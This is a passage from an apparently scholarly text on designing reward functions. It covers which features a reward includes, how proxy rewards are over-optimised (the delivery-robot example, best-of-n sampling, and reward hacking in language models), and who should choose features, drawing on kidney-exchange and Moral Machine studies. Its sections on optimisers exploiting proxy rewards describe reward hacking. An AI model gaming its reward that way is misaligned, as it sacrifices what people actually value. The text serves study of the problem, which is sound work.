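Barron and Barrett repeated the exercise in 1999 with unequal weights. The loss was smaller when the shorter list kept the heaviest attributes, but it was negligible only when the list was almost complete. Fasolo, McClelland and Todd summarised these studies in *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice* (2005) and suspected that the earlier conclusions were too pessimistic. They simulated choices among 21 options with six attributes, 1,000 times for each combination of correlations and weights, to find how many attributes a consumer needs to keep the loss on Barron's scale below 0.1.

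| Correlation between attributes | Weights | Attributes needed, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (0.5) | Equal or unequal | 1 or 2 |
| Negative (−0.11) | Unequal | 1, the heaviest |
| Negative (−0.11) | Equal | 5 |
| Real digital cameras (0 on average) | Equal | 5 |

A correlation of −0.11 is close to the most negative that nine attributes (the number Fasolo and colleagues generated before keeping six) can all have with one another. Their formula for unequal weights gives the heaviest of six attributes 41% of the total weight and the top two together 65%. Fasolo and colleagues also accepted a loss of up to a tenth of the distance from the best option to the worst, which probably explains part of their disagreement with Barron and Barrett about how many attributes are enough.

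McClelland's formulas give another argument for short lists. If two attributes have a correlation of −0.93 and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a model that weights them equally accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the options' true value, while a model that drops the lighter attribute accounts for about 97%. Adding a minor attribute can therefore make a reward worse if its weight is estimated badly.

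Short lists work well, then, when the options are fixed and either the attributes are positively correlated or the list contains the few that matter most. The designers of a reward may not know whether their list contains those few, because they may have missed the most important one. The simulations by Fasolo and colleagues also gave the remaining attributes their correct relative weights, whereas a reward learner has to estimate the weights from people's answers, and a missing feature can bias those estimates. *Comparing the predictive validity of alternatively assessed multi-attribute preference models* (1996) simulated missing attributes and imperfect answers, and found that the quality of the predictions also depended on how preferences were elicited.

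### Fixed routes and open search

The theorem and the studies of real decisions are compatible, because they describe systems with different freedom to search. Suppose the delivery robot has ten units of effort to divide between speed and safety, and a resident's utility is

U = ln(speed) + ln(safety)

Because utility is logarithmic, each extra unit of speed or safety adds less utility than the one before. The town has approved three routes, with speed and safety of (6, 4), (5, 5) and (4, 6). The best is (5, 5), with a utility of ln 25 ≈ 3.22. Maximizing speed alone leads to (6, 4), with a utility of ln 24 ≈ 3.18, which is about 0.04 lower.

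Speed and safety have a correlation of −1 here and count equally, so two of Kusumastuti and John's factors are as bad as they can be. The loss is small only because the three routes are close together. On Barron's scale the loss would still be 1, a total loss, because (6, 4) ties for the worst of the three. We can't tell from a relative measure like this whether the resident would mind.

Now let the robot divide the ten units as it likes:

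| Speed | Safety | Utility | Loss compared with (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3.18 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 1.02 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.23 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 5.52 |

The speed-only reward always favours the next row down, and utility heads towards minus infinity. This is the exchange in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof. Among all divisions with a utility of at least 2.20, the fastest is (9, 1). Moving to (9.1, 0.9) earns a higher reward and lowers utility to 2.10. (The example fits the theorem if the attributes are the logarithms of speed and safety, which can fall as far below zero as one likes.)

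A floor on safety limits the loss. If the robot's hardware guarantees at least two units, the worst outcome it can produce is (8, 2), with a loss of 0.45.

The starting point also matters. A robot that begins at (2, 8) is safe but very slow, and a speed-only reward raises utility until the robot reaches (5, 5). By (8, 2), utility has fallen back to its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If the reward contains the attributes on which extra resources would currently raise utility most, and the robot wastes nothing, then any sufficiently small move that raises the reward also raises utility. To keep that guarantee over larger changes, the designers would have to update the reward along the way.

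Putting safety on the list may not be enough to prevent the collapse. A linear reward of 0.6 × speed + 0.4 × safety includes everything the resident cares about, yet a robot free to divide the ten units will put them all into speed. If the same weights applied to the logarithms of speed and safety, it would choose (6, 4) and lose only 0.04. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study rewards that include every attribute, partly in response to Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only rewards that leave attributes out. The frontier is the set of possible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. They show that if any state on the frontier is bad, some reward that rises with every attribute will lead a strong enough optimiser to a state at least as bad. In their example, a restaurant's software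 values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and may still sacrifice satisfaction completely. Their result shows that such rewards exist, but not how often training would produce one.

### How much search is too much

Search can become dangerous well before it is unlimited. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. A language model writes each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward mixes acceptability with an irrelevant score on which the third answer does very well, so the third answer gets the highest reward, 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the first and 0.48 for the second.

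On the model's ordinary output, this reward correlates strongly with acceptability (0.88). Suppose a system draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With one draw, average acceptability is 0.74. With five draws, it rises to 0.84 because the system usually finds the first answer. With a hundred draws, it falls to 0.47 because the draws almost certainly include the rare third answer. The flaw in this reward is an irrelevant score, but a missing feature can produce the same rise and fall.

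More search doesn't always end this way. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which strong optimisation stays useful if extremely good outcomes are more common than extreme errors in the reward. As extreme errors become relatively more common, strong optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion about capability in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable system that maximises a fixed reward over outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designers specify what they want in impractical detail. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and a system with suitably limited capabilities produces valuable outcomes. In the cases they have in mind, maximising an arbitrary reward leaves people far worse off than acting at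 random would. This is plausible for a system that can rearrange much of the world, but less plausible for a robot that can only choose between streets.

Strong search also tends to reach outcomes unlike those that people judged. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how optimisation pushes language models towards answers that were rare in the data used to learn the reward, and whose scores can depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

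In practice, the feature set needs to be more complete when the system can search more freely or reach outcomes further from those that people compared. For a robot that picks among three approved routes, the designers can check how the routes differ and may need only two or three features. If the robot can plan its own path, speed and passing distance, the features have to cover anything it could give up to save time, including things that never varied in the comparisons. Designers who can't list all of these things can restrict the search instead, for example with a speed limit or a minimum passing distance.

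## Deciding who proposes, approves and excludes features

Before the delivery robot's designers list everything it might trade away, they need to decide who proposes features, who approves them and who can exclude them. A resident may point out that the robot crosses lawns, and the town council may agree that lawn crossings should count. Residents may also prefer routes that keep the noise out of their own street. The council may exclude this preference from the reward, even though residents care about it and it would predict their answers very well.

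The same team often proposes, approves and excludes features. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers that described their approach as participatory. Most of the projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make the key design decisions. Separating the three roles helps because each has different requirements. Anyone who notices a possible feature can propose it. Whoever approves the list needs some right to speak for the people it will affect, and whoever excludes a real concern should explain why to the people who hold it.

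### Who chose the features in a kidney study

In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor trade donors with one another. An algorithm looks for the set of trades that gives kidneys to the most patients. When several sets are equally large, another criterion is needed to decide who gets a kidney. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used ordinary people's judgements to break these ties in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*.

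In one study, researchers asked 100 people online to name four features of a patient that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. They discarded anything the American allocation algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility, and counted the rest.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
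|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health, behavioural (such as diet and drug use) | 53 | 5 |
| Health, general (such as cancer prognosis) | 44 | 9 |
| Having dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Past crimes | 9 | 4 |
| Life expectancy and quality of life after surgery | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| State of mind and mental preparation for surgery | 6 | 0 |

The researchers kept the top three because the count fell sharply after them, and gave each feature two possible values. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. A new group of 289 people then compared all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients.

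Members of the public proposed the features here, and the researchers approved them. More than three times as many people wanted dependents to count as wanted to rule them out, yet respondents to the second survey had no way to give dependents any weight. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of their counts, which show what came to mind in a short survey. They suggest that 30 of the 100 respondents might have said yes to criminal record if asked about it directly. Their question also gave age as an example, which probably raised the count for age.

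How the researchers defined the features also mattered. Respondents put more weight on drinking alcohol than on cancer in remission, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other examples, such as drinking soda and active cancer.

In simulations of five years of matching, the standard algorithm found a kidney for about 62% of patients of every kind. The new one matched the most favoured kind nearly twice as often as the least favoured, and almost all of the difference was among patient–donor pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the learned scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order barely changed the results. The results therefore depended mainly on the order of the patients, which a feature left off the list cannot affect. The decision to drop dependents as a feature may well have influenced who got a kidney more than the exact weights did.

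Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and don't recommend using their weights. They say a real exchange would need input from patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

### What people said when the question was open

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about the same problem. The interviewer first asked which features of a patient should and should not count, and only then went through a prepared list of nine: age, years of life gained, dependents, past behaviour such as drinking or smoking, criminal record, obesity, years on the waiting list, other illnesses, and hours of work after the transplant.

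Almost everyone named age without prompting, and a few brought up healthy habits. Almost everyone also volunteered that features like race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. None of those four was on the prepared list, so an interviewer who only read out the list might never have learned this. People also raised other considerations missing from the list, including a patient's contribution to the community, whether someone with an addiction had sought treatment, and whether the dependents were young children.

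According to the paper, 12 of the 20 interviewees considered dependents relevant, whereas 18 of 100 respondents thought of dependents in the survey by Freedman and colleagues. The samples differ and one is tiny, but the interviewers asked about dependents directly, so we would expect a gap in this direction if the survey mostly counted what came to mind.

The interviewees disagreed about nearly everything on the list except work hours, which most rejected. Those who favoured using age said that younger patients had more to gain, while others worried about discrimination. Some wanted to favour parents because more people would benefit, but others thought this unfair to the childless. Drinking mattered to some because it predicted whether the patient would look after the new kidney, and to others because they held the patient responsible for the disease. If a designer records only that people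 approved "drinking", the record omits these reasons, which determine whether a patient who gave up alcohol ten years ago should still lose priority.

Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one of them explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Several counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, because they had heard that this was the average life expectancy on dialysis. Others thought dependents mattered only if they, or the patient, were young. A linear reward with weights per dependent and per year of waiting would misrepresent all of these people, even though it includes every feature they asked for.

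Four people changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while reasoning about it. Two did so when the interviewer asked for their reasons for or against considering dependents. Another had dismissed work hours but returned to them during a comparison, as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Some of this may be ordinary instability, since Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) found in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that people changed their answers to controversial kidney comparisons 10–18% of the time. These changes are still a good reason to ask people to approve a feature list after they have tried it on some cases, and to show them how each feature will enter the reward.

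### A survey whose designers fixed the attributes

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The designers chose nine factors in advance: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or elderly, men or women, fit or less fit, high or low social status, lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers, passengers or pedestrians, and swerving or staying on course.

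Visitors had the strongest preferences for sparing humans, larger groups and the young. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of higher status. Other researchers then turned such answers into a decision rule. According to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), they gave each option a linear reward over a fixed list of attributes, like the delivery robot's, so that a car could pick the highest-scoring option.

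Despite the enormous sample, no visitor could propose a tenth factor or say that one of the nine should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added the second option. They divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. In the group that had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. In the group that could also answer that the car should treat both equally, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

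Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, conceded that their participants had been unable to state a preference for equality. But they pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options and not in the third, which made equal treatment sound painless. They also published data from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each factor after finishing the dilemmas, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The most common position for gender and fitness was the midpoint, while the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and the lawful remained strong. Only social status differed clearly between the two methods, with visitors favouring high-status people in the dilemmas but choosing equal treatment on the slider. The website had set each slider's starting position from the visitor's own earlier answers, which may have made the two results more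 similar.

Later wordings made the third option more concrete. In a second study, Bigman and Gray described a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) were more specific, telling 102 people what an impartial car would do: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate.

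| Third option | Chose to ignore gender | Chose to ignore age |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat equally" | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Public support for leaving gender out holds however the question is worded, but opinion on age depends on the wording. A designer who cites "the public" in favour of including or excluding age is therefore relying on the responses to one questionnaire.

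Paulo and colleagues also point out that excluding a feature can create ties. If the car ignores gender, a man and a woman in otherwise identical positions get the same score, and the car needs another way to choose. Participants accepted an impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. Designers who exclude a feature should decide, and tell people, how ties will be broken.

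Bigman and Gray asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, and the other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. 89.9% chose the first car. Respondents who compare accidents one at a time give weights to whatever features they are shown, but this question let them exclude features.

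Researchers still use the nine factors. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) applied them to language models, but warned that choices without a neutral option may overstate some preferences. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) generated 10,000 dilemmas from them and scored each model by how far its nine preferences were from the human averages in the original survey. Other things being equal, a model that ignores gender scores as less aligned on this measure than one that favours women as much as the survey's respondents did. Yet nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's study who was given the option of equal treatment chose it.

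### Stakeholders who helped to choose

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and sends it with volunteers to organisations that feed people. Its staff used to match each donation by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year designing a matching algorithm with 23 donors, volunteers, staff and employees of the receiving organisations (*WeBuildAI*, 2019).

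The features came from earlier interviews with such stakeholders about fair allocation. The stakeholders most often mentioned the distance between donor and recipient. They also named clients' income, access to food in the neighbourhood, the size of the organisation, how fast it could hand food out, and how regularly donations arrived. The researchers kept the factors that came up most often and had reliable data. Each participant then trained a personal model by answering comparison questions. Participants could also write down weights themselves and choose whichever version fitted better. For every donation, each personal model ranks the possible recipients, and its ranking counts as a vote.

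When run on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without losing efficiency. *The Right to AI* (2025) summarises the change as a shift towards organisations in communities with more poverty and less access to food, and adds that participants trusted the process more. Participants both named the features and set their weights, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

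Lee and colleagues let a wider range of people propose features than the other two did. Their requirement for reliable data was sensible, but it can exclude a concern because nobody has kept records of it. The people who eat the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know how the food reaches them, that the charity had no contact details for them, and that staff who serve them spoke for their interests. The staff may be a fair substitute on questions of transport, but they are a weaker one on questions such as whether the food is useful to the people who receive it.

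### Which role suits whom

Designers are needed to propose features because they know what the system can measure and what it might sacrifice to raise its score. Freedman and colleagues add that AI researchers are responsible for understanding the consequences of the weights they install. Designers' typical mistake is to treat what is convenient to measure, or what earlier papers used, as all that matters.

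Domain experts can correct factual mistakes. Few members of the public know the prognosis for skin cancer in remission, and a respondent who overestimates the danger will wrongly penalise patients. Experts may also object to what the public wants. One transport researcher told Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* that the Moral Machine's visitors had suggested some unethical actions, such as putting dogs before criminals. Experts go wrong when they present a judgement about values as a technical finding. Freedman and colleagues doubt that medical training helps anyone decide how much a patient's small children should matter. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which kidney specialists preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers, which suggests that these specialists may share the doubt.

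Affected people notice effects that others miss, and they have to live with the result. In the delivery town, it is the neighbour who works nights who will mention the motor. But a team can seldom reach everyone affected, as the example of the food charity's clients shows. Those who do take part also have interests of their own, such as a patient with three children who has an obvious reason to favour dependents.

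A representative sample of the public is less open to that charge and has a better claim to settle trade-offs in a service that everyone pays for. But it can reflect the majority's prejudices, and it handles rare concerns badly. If a feature matters greatly to 2% of patients, about two people in a representative survey of 100 patients will have reason to name it, and a rule that keeps the most popular answers will drop it.

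Language models can suggest many candidate features at almost no cost, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues obtained usable short lists from them. The models are likely to repeat concerns that people often write about and miss those specific to one town or hospital. They also have no stake in the outcome and can't be held accountable for it, which is a reason not to let them approve or exclude features.

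| | Proposing | Approving | Excluding a real concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Yes | Only on whether a measure is feasible | No, but they should report what they can't measure |
| Domain experts | Yes | On factual claims and definitions | They can advise on harm and law |
| Affected people | Yes, and first | Yes | They should be able to object and to appeal |
| Representative public | Yes, but expect gaps | Yes, for public services | Yes, within the limits of people's rights |
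| Language models | Yes, as a supplement | No | No |

This division rests on argument and a few cases, because the studies above did not compare the groups. For a private product with few effects on outsiders, the users could reasonably take the public's place.

### Features that predict choices and should still be left out

A complete feature set captures everything a person cares about, including anything that ought not to count. If some respondents favour patients of one race, a feature list without race is incomplete for them. Adding race would improve predictions of their answers, but it would also build their prejudice into the allocation of kidneys. Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had forced visitors to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want racist cars on the road.

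Lee and colleagues, following earlier political theory, call a policy legitimate when the people it governs have good reason to support it. By that standard, predicting choices is never enough to justify including a feature. Exclusions are easier when people endorse them themselves, as they did with gender in the car studies and race in the kidney interviews. Other exclusions rest on a principle that applies regardless of majority opinion. A German ethics commission ruled in 2017 that driverless cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues observe that policymakers who adopt this rule will have to explain it to a public that strongly prefers to save children.

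Age is harder to decide on in kidney allocation. Many interviewees used it as a stand-in for the years of life a patient would gain. If that is the only reason to include age, the feature list could contain expected years gained instead. Older patients would still get lower priority on average, so the people approving the list have to decide whether they object to the use of age itself or to that result.

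Removing a feature from the list may also fail to remove its influence. Suppose a program learns from an official's choices between pairs of patients. The official knows which of two equally large groups, X or Y, each patient belongs to, and ignores where they live. When a patient from X and a patient from Y are medically equal, the official picks the one from X 70% of the time. The designers delete the group from the program's features but keep the patient's district, and 90% of X live in the north while 90% of Y live in the south.

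Consider the pairs with equal health in which one patient is northern and the other southern:

| Northern patient, southern patient | Share of these pairs | Official picks the northerner |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y | 81% | 70% |
| Both X or both Y | 18% | 50% |
| Y, X | 1% | 30% |

Overall, the official picks the northerner 66% of the time (0.81 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.3). A Bradley–Terry learner therefore assigns a weight of ln(0.66 / 0.34) ≈ 0.66 to living in the north, even though the official doesn't care about districts. This is another case of omitted-attribute bias, here caused by a feature the designers left out on purpose.

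The bias can even grow, because a system that always picks the higher score will prefer the northerner every time. Between medically equal patients from X and Y, the patient from X then wins 90% of the time, compared with 70% under the official. In 81% of such pairs, the patient from X lives in the north and the patient from Y in the south, so the patient from X always wins. In another 18%, both live in the same district, and the patient from X wins half the time.

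Prejudice can enter the weights this way only if respondents knew or could guess the group. Freedman and colleagues showed respondents nothing about race, which helps prevent this. Lee and colleagues went further and left out each organisation's address and type, because these might suggest its clients' race, gender or age and bias the answers.

Even when people answer without prejudice, the results can be unequal if a listed feature is more common in one group. Some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees opposed using criminal records because existing biases in society could carry over into who gets a kidney. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out race doesn't rule out subtler forms of bias. But a feature's correlation with a group isn't enough on its own to disqualify it. Neighbourhood poverty is correlated with race in many American cities, and it is also a direct reason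 to send food there.

When group membership influenced the answers, designers can keep it in the model while they estimate the weights, then give every patient the same value for it when the system makes decisions. In the example, the weight on the group would capture the official's bias, and the weight on the district would be zero. The method requires data on group membership, which patients may not want to give, and it doesn't address listed features that are more common in some groups than in others.

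### A record of the decisions

In 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls the county's hotline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined the official documents and found that the outside stakeholders they named were caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Researchers had documented the concerns of affected families, but no official document mentions the county receiving, considering or rejecting them. Without any record of a decision to leave out their concerns, families can't contest it.

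A short table prevents this. The following one reconstructs some of the decisions in the study by Freedman and colleagues:

| Feature | Who raised it | Who decided, and what | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 of 100 respondents, after the researchers gave it as an example | Researchers approved it, as 30 or 70 | Respondents named it most often |
| Drinking | 53 respondents named behavioural health | Researchers approved it and chose drinking as the measure | Patients can partly control it, and it can contribute to kidney disease |
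| Medical compatibility | Respondents | Researchers left it out | The allocation algorithm already used it |
| Dependents | 18 respondents, with 5 opposed | Researchers left it out | Far fewer mentions than the top three |
| Race | Respondents, as something to rule out | Researchers left it out | Most respondents found it unacceptable |

The features in the last three rows were all omitted, but for different reasons. Medical compatibility was redundant, respondents objected to race on principle, and dependents got too few mentions. New evidence should reopen the question of dependents, and the later interviews provide some, since 12 of 20 people considered dependents relevant. For a system in use, the record should also include the names of the people who disagreed, the listed features that are correlated with an excluded one, and who can ask for a review.

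## Getting people to list what they care about

The table of decisions lists who raised each feature, so a concern that nobody raised is missing from it. The delivery robot's designers need to ask residents in a way that brings out more than the first few concerns they think of. Experiments by decision analysts suggest that people who list their concerns unaided leave out about half of what they later call relevant.

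### Values before routes

Ralph Keeney, the decision analyst who developed value-focused thinking, argues in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that people should state their values first and use them to guide the search for options. People usually find their options first and then think about how to judge them. In his example, the people who develop air pollution standards usually look at parts per million of various pollutants, but if they asked stakeholders about their values, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs.

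When people are shown options, they tend to focus on how the options differ. A resident who sees only routes A and B will talk about minutes and crowds. If both trips take place by day in dry weather, the resident is unlikely to mention noise at night or spray from puddles. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) cites a 1999 study by Leon in which value-focused thinking gave people a more inclusive picture of a decision than thinking about the alternatives did.

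An interviewer should see each resident separately. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, this stops the first speaker's ideas from anchoring everyone else's. The interview starts with a wish list. People often think they have finished it in less than 15 minutes, and the procedure in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, then has them try to double it. Further prompts approach the decision from other directions. For the delivery robot, they might go like this:

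| Prompt | What a resident might say |
|---|---|
| If anything were possible, what would the ideal robot do? | Come when I'm at home, and never get in my way |
| What is wrong with deliveries now? | Vans block the cycle lane, and parcels get wet |
| What could a bad trip lead to? | It could hit a child, or leave ruts in my lawn |
| What would your neighbours say about it? | One works nights and would hear the motor, and another uses a wheelchair and needs the dropped kerb |
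| What would a terrible route look like? | Past the school at half past three |

The designers show real routes only after this. Looking at the routes on a map may then remind a resident of something else, such as a blind corner.

### Asking why each item matters

The answers in the table mix two kinds of objective. People want a fundamental objective for its own sake in the decision at hand, and a means objective because it helps to achieve another objective. Carenini and Poole (2002), in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, give the example of a car safety policy, where reducing loss of life could be a fundamental objective and reducing drunk driving a means to it.

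To tell fundamental objectives from means, the interviewer asks why each item is important. Suppose a resident wants the robot to stay off the shopping street. She explains that the street is crowded, and that crowds matter because the robot passes too close to people, who might be hurt or frightened. Her fundamental objectives are to avoid injuring and frightening people, and staying off the street is a means to both.

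Asking the same question can show that one item covers two separate concerns. One resident may object to lawn crossings because the wheels leave ruts, and another because a machine on his lawn feels like trespassing. Softer tyres would satisfy only the first resident.

Means objectives cause problems in a reward. If the delivery robot loses points both for using the shopping street and for passing close to people, the reward penalizes the same danger twice. The robot also takes the long way round at six in the morning, when the street is empty and the detour benefits nobody. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) therefore recommends including only fundamental objectives in a formal evaluation. Means objectives are still useful for inventing options. For example, "stay off the shopping street" might lead the designers to schedule deliveries before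 the shops open.

The interviewer has to stop asking at some point, because every chain of reasons ends in something like a good life, which doesn't help the robot choose a route. A sensible place to stop is the last answer that the choice of route can noticeably affect. People will also stop at different places. Bond and colleagues give the example of students who want knowledge only because it raises their salary, and others who want it for its own sake.

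The way people trade features off can reveal objectives they haven't listed. A reward that adds up separate features assumes that how much a resident minds one feature doesn't depend on the level of another. Carenini and Poole report that in value-focused thinking, a violation of this assumption almost always means that a fundamental objective is missing or that a means objective has taken its place. In an example from Keeney's book, people's preferences over this year's unemployment and inflation depend on last year's figures, which may show that they also care about how many people lose their jobs. Similarly, a resident who minds close passes much more when the robot is moving fast may have an unlisted objective of not being frightened. Some of the kidney interviewees thought that dependents mattered only if they were young, and an interviewer could have asked why. "Almost always" is a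 practitioners' rule of thumb, though, and some interactions may simply be part of a person's preferences, with no missing objective behind them.

### How much people leave out

In 2008, Bond and colleagues tested whether people can list their own objectives. Participants wrote down everything that mattered to them in a decision. They then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones relevant to them, and matched their own items to the ticked ones. The researchers counted a ticked objective as self-generated if it matched an item the person had written, and as recognised if the person had left it out.

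| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Business school | Business school | Summer internship |
| People analysed | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Relevant items, self-generated | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Relevant items, only recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Missed their most important item | 10% | 35% | Not ranked |
| Missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | Not ranked |

The students in study 1 had all chosen a business school already, so they knew the decision well. The correlation between how many items they listed and how many they recognised was slightly positive (0.18, not significant), whereas it should have been negative if they had left items out through laziness.

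In study 1, students ranked their top ten items straight after seeing which ones they had thought of themselves, and might have favoured those out of pride. In study 2, executives on a weekend course circled their ten most important items on the first day and ranked them by email about a week later. On average, 3.8 of the ten were recognised items. These had an average rank of 5.8, compared with 5.1 for self-generated items, where 1 is the most important. The delay protects only the ranking from any such bias, because the executives had already chosen the ten on the first day.

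The students in Study 3 were still deciding on a summer internship. They had a week to think about what they wanted from it, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. They still missed about half of the items they later ticked. They rated the items they had come up with themselves 7.4 out of 9 for importance and the items they only recognised 6.8, a statistically reliable but small difference.

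The paper also describes a real case at Seagate Software, which the disc-drive maker Seagate Technology had assembled from about a dozen acquisitions. In 1995, Keeney began helping the company set out its objectives. He talked to 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about groups such as customers, shareholders and society, and sent everyone a written list to correct. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them (36%), and only one had named more than half. When Keeney presented the combined list, the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted. Some executives may still have cared little about some of the 39, because agreement in a meeting is weaker evidence than each person ticking the objectives that matter to them.

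Bond and colleagues point out that a choice model built on the factors people report will often suffer from omitted-variable bias, the problem that made the weight on speed negative in the earlier example. They acknowledge that these findings don't show that people made worse decisions because of what they left out.

### Did the master list suggest the concerns?

The researchers wrote the master lists with some help from students. A student who had never thought about "alumni support" might tick it because it sounds like something a sensible applicant would want, in which case the student would have got the concern from the list rather than forgotten it earlier.

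In study 1, however, students left about half of the 28 items blank. They answered anonymously, so they had little reason to show off. A wish to look thorough also wouldn't explain why they later rated the items they recognised as important.

Study 3 included a more direct check. When students rated the items they had ticked, the researchers added a bogus one, "allows me to mentor other employees", which no student had mentioned and which was not on the master list. It got an average rating of 2.9. They also added a baseline item about improving communication skills, which only five students had ticked, and it got 4.7. Recognised items scored much higher, at 6.8.

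The bogus item served its purpose of showing that students read what they were rating, but it is a weak test of suggestion. There was only one such item, and the researchers picked it because they expected interns not to care about it. It also appeared only at the rating stage, so nobody could tick it on the master list. A stronger test would put several attractive but invented concerns on that list and count how many people ticked them. The baseline item is somewhat more informative, because it was plausible and most students still gave it a middling score.

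The count of missed items also depends on how students matched their own items to the list. The internship list included "enhances my resume", "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers" and "is at a well-recognized/respected company". A student who wrote "helps my career" could match it to all three, but one who matched it to a single item would appear to have missed two. Bond and colleagues think that students mostly made the opposite error and matched too generously. One student, for example, matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts. The studies also didn't separate means from fundamental objectives, so some of the missed items may have been means to things the students had already listed, which a reward doesn't need to include.

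The Seagate case is the best answer to the objection, since the 39 objectives came from the executives, not from a list researchers had prepared. We can therefore safely say that people leave out a lot that matters to them. The figure of one half is much less certain, because it depends on how finely the master list divides objectives.

### What helps people to list more

Before their 2010 experiments, Bond and colleagues asked 94 students to list what mattered in buying a poster, showed them a longer list, and asked why they had missed so much. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% described their thinking as too narrow, fixed on a few aspects, and 36% as too shallow, meaning they had not thought hard enough. The three experiments tried to fix one problem or the other.

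In the first study, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for a dissertation topic. They then got a second page with category names, such as personal objectives after graduating, and added an average of 4.5 more. They rated the additions almost as important as the originals (7.3 out of 9, compared with 7.7). The students may have added more because of the categories or because they had a second try.

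In the second experiment, 158 business students had only one attempt to list their objectives for choosing a school. One group saw category names, another saw four sample objectives, and the third had no help. Students with category names listed 12.7 items and those without help 9.2, but both groups then recognised 7.9 missed items on the master list. The category names made the lists more detailed but not more complete. Students who saw sample objectives did worse, recognising 10.8 missed items. Memory research has similarly found that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. The kidney survey that gave age as an example may have had the same problem.

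In the third experiment, 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first and that the ones they miss are just as important.

| Request | Items added | People who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% |
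| Warning, add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, add any, with category names | 3.56 | 81% |

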